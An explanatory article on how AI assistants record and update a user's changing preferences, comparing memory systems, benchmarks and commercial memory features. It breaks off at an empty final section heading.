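# Can AI assistants keep track of what a user currently cares about?

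## What it means to model a person's current priorities

A user model is a computer system's representation of a particular person. It may be a set of notes, a log of old conversations or a pattern of numbers inside a neural network. AI assistants that advise people, filter their messages or make decisions for them depend on such a model, because the right answer often differs from person to person. The model also has to be updated, because a person's priorities can change within months, for example when they change jobs or fall ill.

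*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has told her assistant that she enjoys long, exploratory Socratic discussions. She later becomes a chief executive and now wants short, direct advice, but she mentions only the new job, not the change in preference. If she then asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, and the assistant opens a Socratic dialogue, it has recalled her words accurately but given her the wrong kind of answer.

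### Preferences, priorities and related terms

Several everyday words need fixed meanings before anyone can say what went wrong there.

| Term | Meaning | In the chief executive's case |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | What a person would choose, or rate higher, in a given situation | Faced with a management problem, she would pick the short answer over the dialogue |
| Goal | An outcome a person is trying to bring about | Getting the board to approve her first budget |
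| Value | A standard a person applies across many situations | Fairness towards staff |
| Priority | The weight a person gives one goal or preference against others at a given time | This quarter, speed counts for more than depth |
| Trait | A characteristic that is stable across a person's situations | She has always been curious |
| State | A condition that varies with time and circumstances | Tonight she is tired and curt |

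Her new taste for direct advice fits neither of the last two rows. It will outlast a bad evening, but it is not a fixed part of her character, because another change of job could reverse it. An assistant can therefore go wrong by continuing to follow a preference she has replaced, or by mistaking a single curt evening for a lasting change and cutting short the discussions she still enjoys.

Many stored profiles are in effect lists of likes, which give little guidance when two likes conflict. Suppose an assistant has noted that a user likes both depth and speed. It could answer her question with a long dialogue, which scores 9 out of 10 for depth and 2 for speed, or with a short framework, which scores 4 and 9. If she gives depth a weight of 0.7 and speed a weight of 0.3, the dialogue wins by 6.9 to 5.5. If she swaps the weights, the framework wins by 7.5 to 4.1, although she still likes the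 same things. A profile that omits these weights can therefore lead to bad advice even if everything in it is true.

A plain ranking ("speed before depth") is more informative than the list because it shows which consideration should give way. To work out how much depth she would give up for how much speed, the assistant needs something closer to weights. With or without weights, the ranking holds for a particular time and setting, and on a Sunday afternoon she may well put depth first again.

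### Where an assistant keeps its picture of a user

Most of these assistants run on language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. When a language model writes a reply, it can draw on its internal settings, which come from training, and on the text it receives as input. That text has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount the model can take in at once. Developers can later adjust the internal settings by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In principle, they could fine-tune a separate copy for every user. More commonly, information about the user arrives through the context window, either as earlier conversations or as saved memory. Saved memory consists of notes that the product keeps between conversations and supplies at the start of each new one.

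Saved memory is an explicit user model that people can read, check and edit. A typical entry might be "12 March: prefers exploratory discussion". According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, the first version of ChatGPT's saved memory relied heavily on users telling the assistant what to store, and entries could become outdated or incomplete. In April 2025, OpenAI also allowed the assistant to refer to past conversations, using a background process called "dreaming" that picks out useful information from the chat history.

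A user model can also be implicit. If the assistant receives all the old conversations, everything the chief executive has revealed is somewhere in that text, but the sentence "she now wants direct advice" appears nowhere in it. The assistant has to work that out again every time, which can mean reading a lot of text. The six-month histories that Li and colleagues generated for their simulated users average about 163,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), or roughly a 400-page book.

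The other implicit kind is in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and reply. These may encode a guess about the user that nobody wrote down, for instance that she is an expert or that she is upset. The guess can still shape the reply, but the user has no list where she can find and correct it. An explicit record, by contrast, is missing anything its writer failed to note. Real assistants combine all of these, so deleting an entry from saved memory may not remove the information from old conversations.

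Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to test how well AI assistants track a user's current priorities. A benchmark score is hard to interpret without the chance level, the score that random guessing would get. HorizonBench offers five candidate replies per question, so its chance level is 20%. The best of the 25 models in its main test scored 52.8%.

### A hidden state and a revisable belief

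Li and colleagues give the chief executive's problem a simple formal description before building their benchmark. They describe a user by preference dimensions, such as the structure or emotional tone she wants in a reply. At any time, each dimension has one value from a finite set, and the full list of current values is the user's hidden state, uₜ. The term "hidden state" comes from statistics, where it means any changing quantity that nobody observes directly, so it is broader than the psychologist's "state" in the table above. The hidden state stays the same from one conversation to the next unless a life event changes part of it. Because preferences are connected, one event may change several at once. For example, a new diet affects the choice of restaurant, which affects plans with friends.

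The assistant sees only the history Hₜ, which is all the conversations up to now. It doesn't see the hidden state uₜ or which dimensions an event has affected. The quality of a reply depends only on uₜ, so the history matters only as evidence about it. A reply gets no credit for matching something the user said in March if she no longer wants it.

Probability theory has a standard treatment for problems of this shape. The assistant holds a belief, meaning a probability for each possible hidden state, and revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in:

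P(state | evidence) = P(evidence | state) × P(state) ÷ P(evidence)

A state gains probability to the extent that it makes the evidence more likely than the other states do. Because the user's hidden state can change, each update has two steps. The first shifts some probability towards states she may have moved into since her last message, and the second applies Bayes' rule to what she has just written.

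Invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose the chief executive wants either exploratory replies or direct ones, and the assistant, based on her earlier request, puts the probabilities at 0.90 and 0.10. She then mentions her new job but doesn't say what kind of replies she now wants. If a promotion like this makes 20% of people who liked exploration prefer directness, and nobody switches the other way, the probability that she wants exploratory replies falls to 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, and the probability that she wants direct ones rises to 0.28.

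Next she writes, "Just give me your recommendation." People who want direct replies might write this in 60% of such conversations, and people who like exploration might write it in 15%, such as when they are tired. Multiplying these rates by the prior probabilities gives 0.28 × 0.60 = 0.168 for "direct" and 0.72 × 0.15 = 0.108 for "exploratory". By Bayes' rule, we divide each by their sum, 0.276, so the probability of "direct" is now 0.61.

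Without the first step, which accounted for the promotion, the same message would have raised "direct" from 0.10 to only 0.31. The assistant would still have favored the Socratic approach, even though it had read the message correctly. A second message of the same kind would raise the 0.61 to 0.86 if it is independent evidence. It isn't independent if she wrote both messages in the same rushed ten minutes, because one passing state explains both.

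The rule is mainly useful for evaluating chat assistants, which do not normally do this calculation explicitly. It separates the quantities an assistant has to get right: how sure it was before, how often events of this kind change people, and how strongly a remark points to one preference over another.

### How often life events change preferences

The 20% in the example was a guess. Li and colleagues needed a measured figure for the program that generates their simulated users, so they surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks, about two weeks apart. In every survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences about things such as food, daily rhythms, risk and work style on a seven-point scale, and predicted their ratings for the remaining surveys. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, then listed and rated six of their preferences that it might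 affect. In the following survey, they reported whether the planned experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again. The surveys produced 83,024 ratings in total.

Of the planned events, 470 had taken place or were under way by the next survey and had all six ratings at both dates. For 17.5% of these events (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%), two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. The ratings that moved this far changed by 3.64 points on average, more than the distance from the neutral midpoint of the scale to either end.

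The share of events depends heavily on the three-point threshold. It is 69.6% with a threshold of one point, 45.7% with two and 6.6% with four. The looser counts probably include many people who gave a 5 one week and a 6 a fortnight later for no particular reason. Even the three-point count measures events rather than individual preferences. The events that qualified had an average of 2.61 large moves, so these make up only about one in thirteen of all the ratings tied to the 470 events. (The count excludes events with one large move or with six.) With one in thirteen instead of 20%, the chief executive's message would leave "direct" at 0.45 rather than 0.61. Becoming a chief executive is a bigger change, though, than most of what people plan for the next two weeks.

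The published results don't include a comparison with people who experienced no event. Li and colleagues do not report how often ratings change by three points without one, so we cannot tell how much of the 17.5% the events caused. Some of it must be ordinary inconsistency in how people fill in surveys. The data for a comparison exist. Some participants had to delay or cancel their plans, and Li and colleagues left those cases out of the main estimate. All participants also rated the 52 standing preferences throughout the study.

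Li and colleagues also released the participants' forecasts of their own ratings without saying how accurate they were. There is reason to expect these forecasts to be biased, because economists have found that people overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones, an error called projection bias. If the forecasts show this bias, asking the chief executive before her promotion what she would want afterwards would have been of limited help.

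The sample also calls for caution. All but one of the 160 participants were between 18 and 39, and 139 worked in data annotation or AI training, where rating things is part of the job. Participants chose both the events and the preferences at risk, which should make the share of changes higher than it would be for randomly chosen preferences. But planned experiences exclude unexpected events such as diagnoses and redundancies. Li and colleagues used a probability of 15% per life event for their simulated users. That is a defensible reading of the data, though the missing comparison weakens it too.

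### How much people vary from one setting to the next

People also behave differently in different settings without any event to explain it. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tried to measure how large this variation is. They took 5,001 posts by 1,667 users of the discussion site Reddit, three posts per person, each from a different forum. Two software tools extracted emotional and psychological cues from every post. The language model GPT-4o then filled in standard questionnaires from those cues as if it were the post's author, which yielded scores on 26 dimensions of personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. Harry and colleagues treat each score as a sum:

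score = trait + state + measurement error

The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that comes from the trait term, was 26% with one extraction tool and 28% with the other. The paper assigns the remaining 72 to 74% to state, and concludes that how people come across depends two to three times as much on context as on stable differences between them.

Harry and colleagues estimate state and error together, so the 74% contains both. They argue that noise cannot be the explanation, because the shares are almost identical across 26 dimensions and two tools, and because posts from a forum about suicide score higher on neuroticism, as one would expect. The neuroticism result is some evidence for their view, since it shows that the scores reflect something real about the posts. But the similarity of the shares suggests noise. If the scores were pure noise, unrelated to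 the author, the average of three scores would still differ from person to person, with a third of the variance of a single score. An estimate that ignores this would put the between-person share at ⅓ ÷ (⅓ + 1), or 25%, on every dimension, which is just below the reported figures. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that having three posts per person inflates the between-person share, and call their 26% an upper bound.

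Harry and Feng (2026), two members of the same team, state in *Personas Are Not People* that the earlier figure did not correct for measurement noise. They put the corrected between-person share at about 1% for the five main personality traits. The other 99% is not all state, because it still includes error. There is also reason to suspect that this error is large, since the two extraction tools' scores for the same dimension of the same post correlated at only 0.06 on average. Harry and colleagues attribute this to differences in calibration, but a correlation does not change when one tool merely scores higher than the other or spreads its scores more widely. It is safer to conclude that a single Reddit post, scored this way, carries very little information about what is stable in its author.

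Other research better supports the general claim that people vary a great deal from moment to moment. Harry and Feng cite a 2009 analysis by William Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher of fifteen experience-sampling studies, in which participants repeatedly report on their own behaviour during daily life. Most of the variation in trait-related behaviour in those studies was also within individuals rather than between them. An assistant should therefore expect its user to sound different at work and at home, but designers should not build the 74% figure into it.

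Harry and colleagues also asked whether language models adjust to a user's state. They asked three models 127 questions, each time with either no description of the user or one of six psychological descriptions, such as a distressed person seeking reassurance or a driven person who wants action. Adding a description changed the replies, but which description they added made little difference. The models are old (GPT-4o and two small open ones), and 77 of the 127 questions came from an international opinion survey, where it is not obvious that an anxious person should get a different answer from a confident one.

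The results of a second test are harder to dismiss. Three reward models (models trained to score replies as people would) scored identical replies with the different user descriptions attached. When the description was of the distressed user, one model scored the replies 0.76 standard deviations higher than it did with no description, and another scored them 1.12 standard deviations lower. The two models can't both be right about what such a person would want, and developers use reward models like these to train assistants.

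Storing a fixed description also has a drawback, because a model that works from one makes a person behave almost identically everywhere, whereas the chief executive behaves differently on her Sunday afternoons. Harry and Feng had a language model act out the same 1,667 Reddit users from written profiles that never changed. Differences between people accounted for about 91% of the variation in the model's behaviour, and naming the forum in the prompt reduced this only to 80%. The share for the real users was 1%, but their Reddit scores were noisy, so the true share is surely higher and the contrast less stark than these figures suggest.

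### What developers ask of their models

Developers have begun to write down how a model should treat a user's wishes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists misunderstanding the task among the ways an assistant can end up pursuing the wrong objective. It gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all her files. It also separates root-level rules from defaults that users and developers can override. A user can therefore have replies as short and blunt as she likes, but the assistant can't override a root-level rule based on what it infers about her tastes. OpenAI revised the text again on October 29, 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists clearer guidance on human intent, memory and personalization among the changes.

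The requirement is stricter for assistants that act as well as talk. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that, since September 2025, an agent may act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, covering the permitted actions, subgoals and costs. The agent should also prefer reversible steps. Explicit agreement is easy enough to check, but implicit agreement depends on the user model, because the assistant has to judge what the user would accept today. Much of its evidence may be out of date, for example if it comes from before the user changed jobs.

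## Forms in which an assistant can record a user's priorities

An assistant can keep every conversation word for word and reinterpret them each time it needs to judge what the user would accept today. Or it can keep a short list of conclusions, each with its evidence and a note on whether it still holds. The more a system interprets in advance, the less the model has to do when a question arrives, but the harder it is to correct an error or omission made at that earlier stage.

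### Raw history and retrieved passages

The simplest method is to store only the conversations and put all of them in the context window. Nothing gets lost and saving them takes no extra processing, but the model has to reread everything for each request. The typical history in one of the benchmarks used in *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is 31,855 tokens long. If a history outgrows the window, part of it has to be cut. When this happened in its tests, *STARK* (Jain, Jha and colleagues, 2026) kept the most recent part. Doing so would eventually remove what the chief executive said in March.

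A model may also fail to use information in its context window. In the PrefEval benchmark, a user states a preference, has ten exchanges of filler with the model, and then makes a request to which the preference applies. In *Leto*, Chen and Paracha (2026) found that an agent with the complete history respected the preference in 3.3% of cases, compared with 1.4% for an agent with no history. The agent with the history ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and current models would probably do much better.

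With retrieval, the system cuts the history into passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. When a request arrives, the model receives only the passages closest in meaning to the request. This takes little compute, but it misses relevant passages that don't resemble the request. Chen and Paracha give the example of a wheelchair user who asks for a hotel without mentioning the wheelchair. A search for similar text finds what she has said about hotels, and the assistant books one she can't use. Similarly, the chief executive's question about respect could bring back old discussions of leadership and leave out the message about her new job. Retrieval scored 13.1% on PrefEval.

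### Fact lists and written profiles

Mem0, a 2025 memory system that researchers often use for comparison, stores short facts about the user, such as "prefers exploratory discussion", which a language model extracts from each session. The system reconciles new facts with those it already holds. When the user makes a request, it retrieves the most similar facts and adds them to the context. This requires extra model calls after each session, but the assistant then reads a few sentences instead of months of conversation, and the user can read them too. Mem0 scored 33.5% on PrefEval.

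Extracting facts about a user into a list discards the circumstances in which she mentioned them. As Lu and colleagues point out, a taste that she has confirmed many times and a passing remark end up in the same form. The list is also hard to update. If new facts overwrite old ones, nobody can tell later whether the user changed her mind or only asked the assistant to drop the subject. If old facts stay, the list contains conflicting entries, and nothing marks which is current.

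Leto, Chen and Paracha's own system fixes some of this by using each fact as an index entry that points to the original messages. The agent receives those messages along with the fact, so it still has access to qualifications that the extraction missed. A newer fact supersedes an older one without deleting it. The drawback is that the system has to store every conversation.

A written profile is a page about the user that a model rewrites between conversations. The assistant receives the whole page with every request, so the page would include the wheelchair when the user asks for a hotel. Leto keeps such a profile alongside its index, and scored 60.5% on PrefEval, 16.3 points above the next best memory system. Chen and Paracha attribute this largely to the profile. Of the contexts that Leto supplied, 84% contained at least 40% of the content words of the relevant preference, compared with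 12% to 69% for the other systems.

Leto keeps its profile short by merging related facts and leaving out preferences that have been replaced. The chief executive's profile would therefore show that she likes direct advice, but not that she once wanted the opposite. Summaries also tend to lose exact details. Lu and colleagues tested a rewritten summary on VitaBench 2.0, a benchmark of 771 errands, such as ordering a delivery or booking travel, for 56 users. One agent that relied on the summary completed 61% of the errands at least once in four attempts, but only 7% in all four. They attribute this to the agent having to reconstruct the user's exact choice on every attempt and not always arriving at the same one.

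### Graphs of preferences, goals and constraints

STARK, which Jain and colleagues built at Amazon, maintains two graphs (sets of items joined by labelled links) for each user. The episodic graph holds dated events and links such as "led to". The insight graph holds conclusions about the user, including preferences, goals and constraints, and links them to the user with labels such as PREFERS, WANTS, VALUES and AVOIDS. If an event gave rise to a link between two conclusions, that event becomes the link's label. For example, "became chief executive" could connect "exploratory discussion" to "direct recommendations", and an agent could trace the change back to its cause.

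STARK also scores how well the evidence supports each conclusion. It counts the supporting episodes, n, and calculates w, the share of resolved episodes in which acting on the conclusion turned out well. A language model judges this from the conversation. With the published settings, the formulas are:

strength s = σ(0.7 × log₂(1 + n) + 0.5 if w is above 0.5)

confidence c = σ(0.5 × n − 2 × w × (1 − w))

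rank = s × c × (0.5 + w)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Strength rises quickly over the first few episodes and then levels off. Mixed outcomes reduce confidence.

The graph keeps contradictory conclusions. According to Jain and colleagues, STARK weighs the evidence, context and recency, and shows the user the trade-off if the conclusions remain tied. But the ranking formula has no term for dates. Suppose the chief executive had fifteen successful Socratic conversations before her promotion and has had one successful direct one since. The Socratic preference ranks higher, at 1.45 to 0.72, even though it is outdated. Right after such a change, the assistant has to notice the dates of the underlying events to correct the ranking.

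Most of the time and computation goes into writing the record. Each conversation needs two passes by a language model, which take about 6 seconds and 4,300 tokens. A later request retrieves about 3,800 tokens in about three-quarters of a second, however long the history is.

On RealPref, a benchmark with 1,300 preferences from 100 users, a judge model gave STARK's open-ended answers an average of 4.19 out of 5. Mem0 scored 4.02, and the best model given the full history scored 2.15. STARK's score fell to 2.95 when Jain and colleagues removed the insight graph, and to 3.70 without the evidence scores. Storing conclusions separately therefore seems to help with preferences. Comparisons between systems are less reliable, because each team tests its rivals' systems alongside its own. Zep, another graph-based memory, scored 3.90 on RealPref but came last among the memory systems in Chen and Paracha's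 PrefEval test, at 9.4%.

Jain and colleagues also tried STARK for eight weeks with 40 account managers who negotiate with vendors. Across 600 deals, it cut the number of rounds per deal by 18%. Roughly 40% of the overall gain came from a feature that fills gaps in a user's graph with conclusions about similar users. That makes sense for new employees who want the same outcomes as their colleagues, but a conclusion about similar users isn't evidence of what this user cares about. The managers preferred to accept or dismiss inferred conclusions themselves rather than have the assistant act on them.

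### Belief records

HabitusMem, the system that Lu and colleagues describe, starts from the same two-step Bayesian update as the chief executive's probability calculation, but they use it only as a guide to what a good record should contain. The system estimates no numerical probabilities. Instead, a language model that they call the writer reads the history and the current request and produces one line of text per belief, with four fields:

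- claim, a fact, preference or constraint concerning the user
- evidence, the messages or choices that support the claim
- scope, the situations in which it applies
- status, which is active, superseded or retracted

A belief is superseded when a later preference has replaced it, and retracted when the user has asked the assistant to stop using it, even if it is still true. A chief executive who tells her assistant to stop bringing up her marathon training may well still be training. If the assistant deleted the entry, it would have no record of her request and could pick up the subject again from an old conversation.

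The writer passes only the beliefs relevant to the request to a separate agent, which answers the question or carries out the errand. Lu and colleagues justify this selection with a small mathematical example. Suppose a history contains two independent yes-or-no facts, the memory has room for one, and the user is equally likely to ask about either. A writer that knows the question can always keep the right fact, but one that doesn't will cause a wrong answer at least a quarter of the time.

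The writer is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model. Its final stage of training combines four tasks:

| Task | What the writer learns to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct writing | Turn a raw history and a request into records | 18,529 |
| State update | Revise existing records in the light of new messages | 6,270 |
| Request projection | Pick out the records that a question depends on | 6,379 |
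| Action projection | Pick out the exact products, sizes, addresses and times that an errand needs | 3,196, each used three times |

An earlier version of the writer produced most of the target records for the last three tasks. Lu and colleagues checked the format of these records but not their accuracy.

HabitusMem writes its records again from the raw history whenever the history or the request changes. It doesn't keep old records, although its writer is trained to update them. An error therefore doesn't have to carry over from one request to the next, but the user has no lasting document to open and correct. Each new request requires reading about 7,100 tokens and, by the reported totals, takes around 17 seconds on one graphics processor. The agent then receives about 515 tokens instead of nearly 32,000.

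Lu and colleagues tested HabitusMem with two agents, one running on the large open model Qwen3.5-397B and the other on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Besides VitaBench, they used PersonaMem-v2, a set of 5,000 multiple-choice questions about users with long histories. The table gives percentages, with Qwen first and DeepSeek second. A-MEM is a system of linked notes.

| Memory | PersonaMem-v2, correct answers | VitaBench, average reward | VitaBench, success in all four attempts |
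|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 / 26.6 | 9.0 / 8.3 | 1.8 / 1.3 |
| Retrieved passages | 46.0 / 39.1 | 28.6 / 22.5 | 8.6 / 5.6 |
| Mem0 | 47.0 / 41.2 | 28.4 / 26.4 | 6.4 / 4.8 |
| Rewritten summary | 48.4 / 43.8 | 31.4 / 31.2 | 7.0 / 8.7 |
| A-MEM | 48.9 / 40.8 | 29.6 / 31.7 | 10.0 / 8.4 |
| HabitusMem | 53.7 / 48.4 | 32.9 / 35.7 | 13.1 / 12.8 |
| Full history | 56.9 / 52.7 | 33.8 / 31.2 | 13.0 / 11.0 |

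HabitusMem beats the other memory systems on all of these measures. Agents given the full history still answer more PersonaMem-v2 questions correctly, and Lu and colleagues suspect this is because the answer options show them which preference to look for. When the agents had to write their own replies, a judge model preferred those based on HabitusMem (0.33 against 0.23 with Qwen, and 0.38 against 0.30 with DeepSeek). On the errands, HabitusMem's lead over full history (last column) is one errand with Qwen and about fourteen with DeepSeek.

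Exact details matter most on the errands. In one, a user who had forgotten to buy dog food asked the agent to order some without naming a brand, flavour, size or address, all of which the records supplied. When the usual chicken flavour was out of stock, another record showed that she had already put the beef version in her cart, and the agent bought that.

The four fields explain little of the gain. Lu and colleagues trained another writer on the same examples with evidence, scope and status removed, and it scored only 1.3 and 1.9 points lower on PersonaMem-v2. With Qwen, it succeeded in all four attempts on 17.3% of the errands, against 13.1% for the writer trained with all four fields. Letting the trained writer see the request mattered far more. When it could not see the request, accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 fell to about 40% with Qwen and 34% with DeepSeek. Leaving the state-update task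 out of training changed accuracy by about a point at most, up with one agent and down with the other.

That last result may reflect the design of PersonaMem-v2 more than the task itself. The writer is given only the beginning of each history, typically less than a quarter of it, so it can't record later changes in preference. Giving it mostly recent messages instead made the answers slightly worse. The benchmark therefore offers little evidence on whether belief records help an assistant keep up with recent changes.

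Lu and colleagues tested the fields more directly with 90 short constructed cases, ten for each of nine conditions. They varied one detail of the history and kept the question and its four possible answers the same. In the ten cases with a retracted preference, the writer marked the retraction every time, but the Qwen agent answered only one correctly and the DeepSeek agent two. That is about as well as random guessing would do, or slightly worse. The reason may be that a record has to mention a preference to forbid its use. Each agent correctly answered nine of the ten cases with a superseded preference.

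Qwen and DeepSeek differed in whether they respected the scope of a preference. In ten cases, a preference applied only when the user was with a partner, and the question was about time alone. The records stated this limit in all ten. Qwen respected it each time, while DeepSeek did so only twice. Ten cases per experimental condition is a small number, but DeepSeek's failures are too frequent to be slips, and better records alone wouldn't prevent them.

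### The chief executive's record in two formats

An invented example makes it easier to compare the formats. After a few months, a fact list for the chief executive might contain these entries:

- Enjoys exploratory, Socratic discussion
- Is a chief executive
- Wants direct recommendations
- Wants answers in one line
- Is training for a marathon

As belief records, the same history might look like this:

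| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys exploratory, Socratic discussion | Said so on 12 March | Work questions | Superseded in June |
| Enjoys exploratory, Socratic discussion | Said so on 12 March | Outside work | Active |
| Is a chief executive | Said so on 2 June | All situations | Active |
| Wants direct recommendations | Inferred from messages on 9 and 16 June | Work questions | Active |
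| Wants answers in one line | Asked for this on 16 June while boarding a flight | That conversation only | Active |
| Is training for a marathon | Mentioned it in April, and on 20 June asked the assistant to stop bringing it up | All situations | Retracted |

An assistant could draw the following answers from each version:

| Question | From the fact list | From the belief records |
|---|---|---|
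| Has she ever enjoyed Socratic discussion? | Yes | Yes |
| Does she want it for work questions now? | Unclear, because two entries conflict | No |
| How strong is the evidence that she wants directness? | Unknown | Two messages, but no outright statement |
| Should replies still be one line long? | Yes (wrong) | No |
| May the assistant ask about the marathon? | Yes (wrong) | No |
| How much depth would she give up for speed? | Unknown | Unknown |

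If the assistant had overwritten the first entry in the list, the list would be right about work questions, but it wouldn't show that she used to want something else, or that she still enjoys a long discussion on a Sunday.

### Why the weights are missing

Neither version records the relative importance of her goals, which is needed to answer the last question. The other formats don't record it either, and none of these systems has a field for comparing one goal with another. Any format that stores text can hold the sentence "this quarter, speed matters more than depth", but she would have to say something like it first.

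Some of them do store numbers that look like weights. STARK's strength score measures how many episodes support a conclusion. Leto gives every memory a utility index, which starts from a forecast, u₀, and moves as feedback arrives:

u = (k × u₀ + sum of outcomes) ÷ (k + n)

Here n is the number of outcomes so far, each counted as 1 for a confirmation or 0 for a correction, and k sets the forecast's weight. The index helps decide which memories the agent receives, and Chen and Paracha describe it as a heuristic. Neither number measures importance to the user. If the chief executive has mentioned coffee in forty conversations and fairness to her staff in two, coffee will have the higher strength score, even though she would much sooner give up coffee than treat her staff unfairly. STARK comes closest to handling this well when it shows her the trade-off and lets her decide.

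### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store

The commercial assistants use mixtures of these formats, and two of them changed format during 2026. ChatGPT moved from a list towards a written profile. According to OpenAI's June announcement, *Dreaming*, the background process that had supplemented the list since 2025 now maintains the memory and revises it as time passes. For example, an entry about a coming trip to Singapore in July becomes one about a past trip once July is over. Windows Report writes that adherence to users' preferences in OpenAI's own tests rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. Better updating evidently helped, but ChatGPT still did not follow the preference in more than a quarter of the 2026 tests.

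OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from late October 2026, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources ChatGPT may draw on. Users can view and correct the memory summary, but it may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. A "Sources" panel below a reply can show which chat or file contributed to it, though not necessarily every factor. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a piece of information without deleting its source. To remove the information completely, a user has to delete it from the summary, saved memories, chats, files and any connected app.

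Some users have good reason to go back to the old list where that option is available, because a summary that the system keeps rewriting is a poor substitute for instructions they have worded carefully. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user describes the list as "a lightweight configuration layer".

Claude's memory used to be a summary of the user's chats, updated every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude now saves individual topics during the conversation, so a new deadline is available in the next chat. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes these topics as short files that users can read, edit or delete one by one. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Users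 on paid plans can also ask Claude to search old conversations, which it does by retrieval. Deleting a conversation used to remove the memories that came from it, but users now have to delete those separately.

Gemini draws on past chats, the user's own instructions and, for those who opt in, data from other Google products. A Google help page dated March 2026 lists Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and Search among these products. At that time, this feature, called "Personal Intelligence", was available only to paying users in the United States. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that users can also type in facts for Gemini to remember. Users control what Gemini infers from other data mainly by controlling the sources. To make it forget something from a connected app, a user has to delete every chat containing the information and disconnect the app.

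The chief executive could therefore correct an outdated preference fairly easily in Claude's topic files or ChatGPT's summary, if she thought to look. In Gemini, she could add an instruction that she now wants direct advice, but the old conversations would remain as evidence of the opposite unless she deleted them.

### What ChatGPT saved about its users

Two studies have examined ChatGPT memories, both from before the redesign of June 2026. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the chat histories of 80 users, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. Of these users, 65 had memory entries, 2,050 in total. In 84 cases, or 4%, the entry followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember, save or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without such a request. By contrast, OpenAI's announcement describes saved memories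 as relying on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember an upcoming trip.

The 96% figure comes from a search for particular words, which misses requests in unusual wording. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used a search that allowed for spelling mistakes and covered several languages. They found that over 95% of the memory entries of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had no explicit request behind them. Both studies may have missed some indirect requests, but these would have to be very common to change the finding that most entries were unrequested. Because users never asked ChatGPT to store most of these entries, they may not know that there is anything to correct.

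Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the entries were grounded in what the user had said. This figure is the average share of words in an entry that also appeared in the user's history, including earlier memories. When entries were compared with only the message that triggered them, the overlap was 47%. Word overlap is weak evidence that an entry is accurate, since a long history contains most common words anyway. Their second check is a better guide. GPT-4o compared each entry with the history and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see.

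Some of the inferences concern preferences that an assistant might later act on. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored the claim that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user could have been looking for a present for someone else, and the entry has no evidence field to show where it came from. Dash and colleagues found desires, a category that includes preferences and goals, in about 38% of all entries.

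Even an accurate entry can be wrong about how long something will last. Zaman and Hoque, who looked mainly at health, found that ChatGPT's memory tended to record temporary symptoms as permanent diagnostic traits. An entry with a scope and a date could have distinguished a user who slept badly one week from a user with insomnia.

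## Asking users what matters to them

ChatGPT was guessing when it saved that a user liked Nirvana after one request for similar bands. One question would have shown whether the music was for the user or someone else. Questions can also supply the weights that the stored formats lack. A traveller may never have said how much comfort she would give up for a lower fare, but she can choose between a cheaper flight and a more comfortable one. Researchers use the term elicitation for finding out people's preferences by asking them questions or offering them choices. The designer has to decide what to ask about, how to ask, how much each answer should change the user model, and when to stop.

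### What to ask about, and in what form

Most of the things an assistant could ask about don't matter to the person using it. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users and tasks with 20 to 30 possible preferences each, such as level of detail or use of humour. The average user cared about only two to four of them, so a question picked at random would usually be wasted.

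A question is also wasted if the answer can't change what the assistant does. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, GPT-5 wrote three candidate questions for each part of a recommendation. Two researchers rated whether the answers would reveal preferences that could affect that part, and kept the best one.

The same subject can come up in several forms. Suppose the chief executive asks her assistant to book a flight.

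| Form | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What matters to you on this trip?" | Can bring up something the assistant hadn't considered | Takes effort, and the answer may be vague |
| Yes/no question | "Is cost your top priority?" | Quick to answer | Covers only what the assistant thought of |
| Example to label | "Would you take a 6 a.m. flight for $180?" | Concrete, and good for unusual cases | One case may not apply to others |
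| Pair to compare | "$180 with a stopover, or $320 direct?" | Shows how she trades one goal against another | She may dislike both |

The best type of question seems to depend on how clear the user's need is. In *When and How to Ask* (2026), 328 people chose between possible replies from a recommendation system. When the need was still vague, they mostly picked questions about attributes, and as it became clearer, they increasingly picked questions about particular items. The study measured which questions people prefer, and these may not be the ones that produce better recommendations. In *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026), an algorithm that mixed several question types gave better early investment recommendations than previous methods, but it was tested only on simulated investors.

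### Turning a choice into weights

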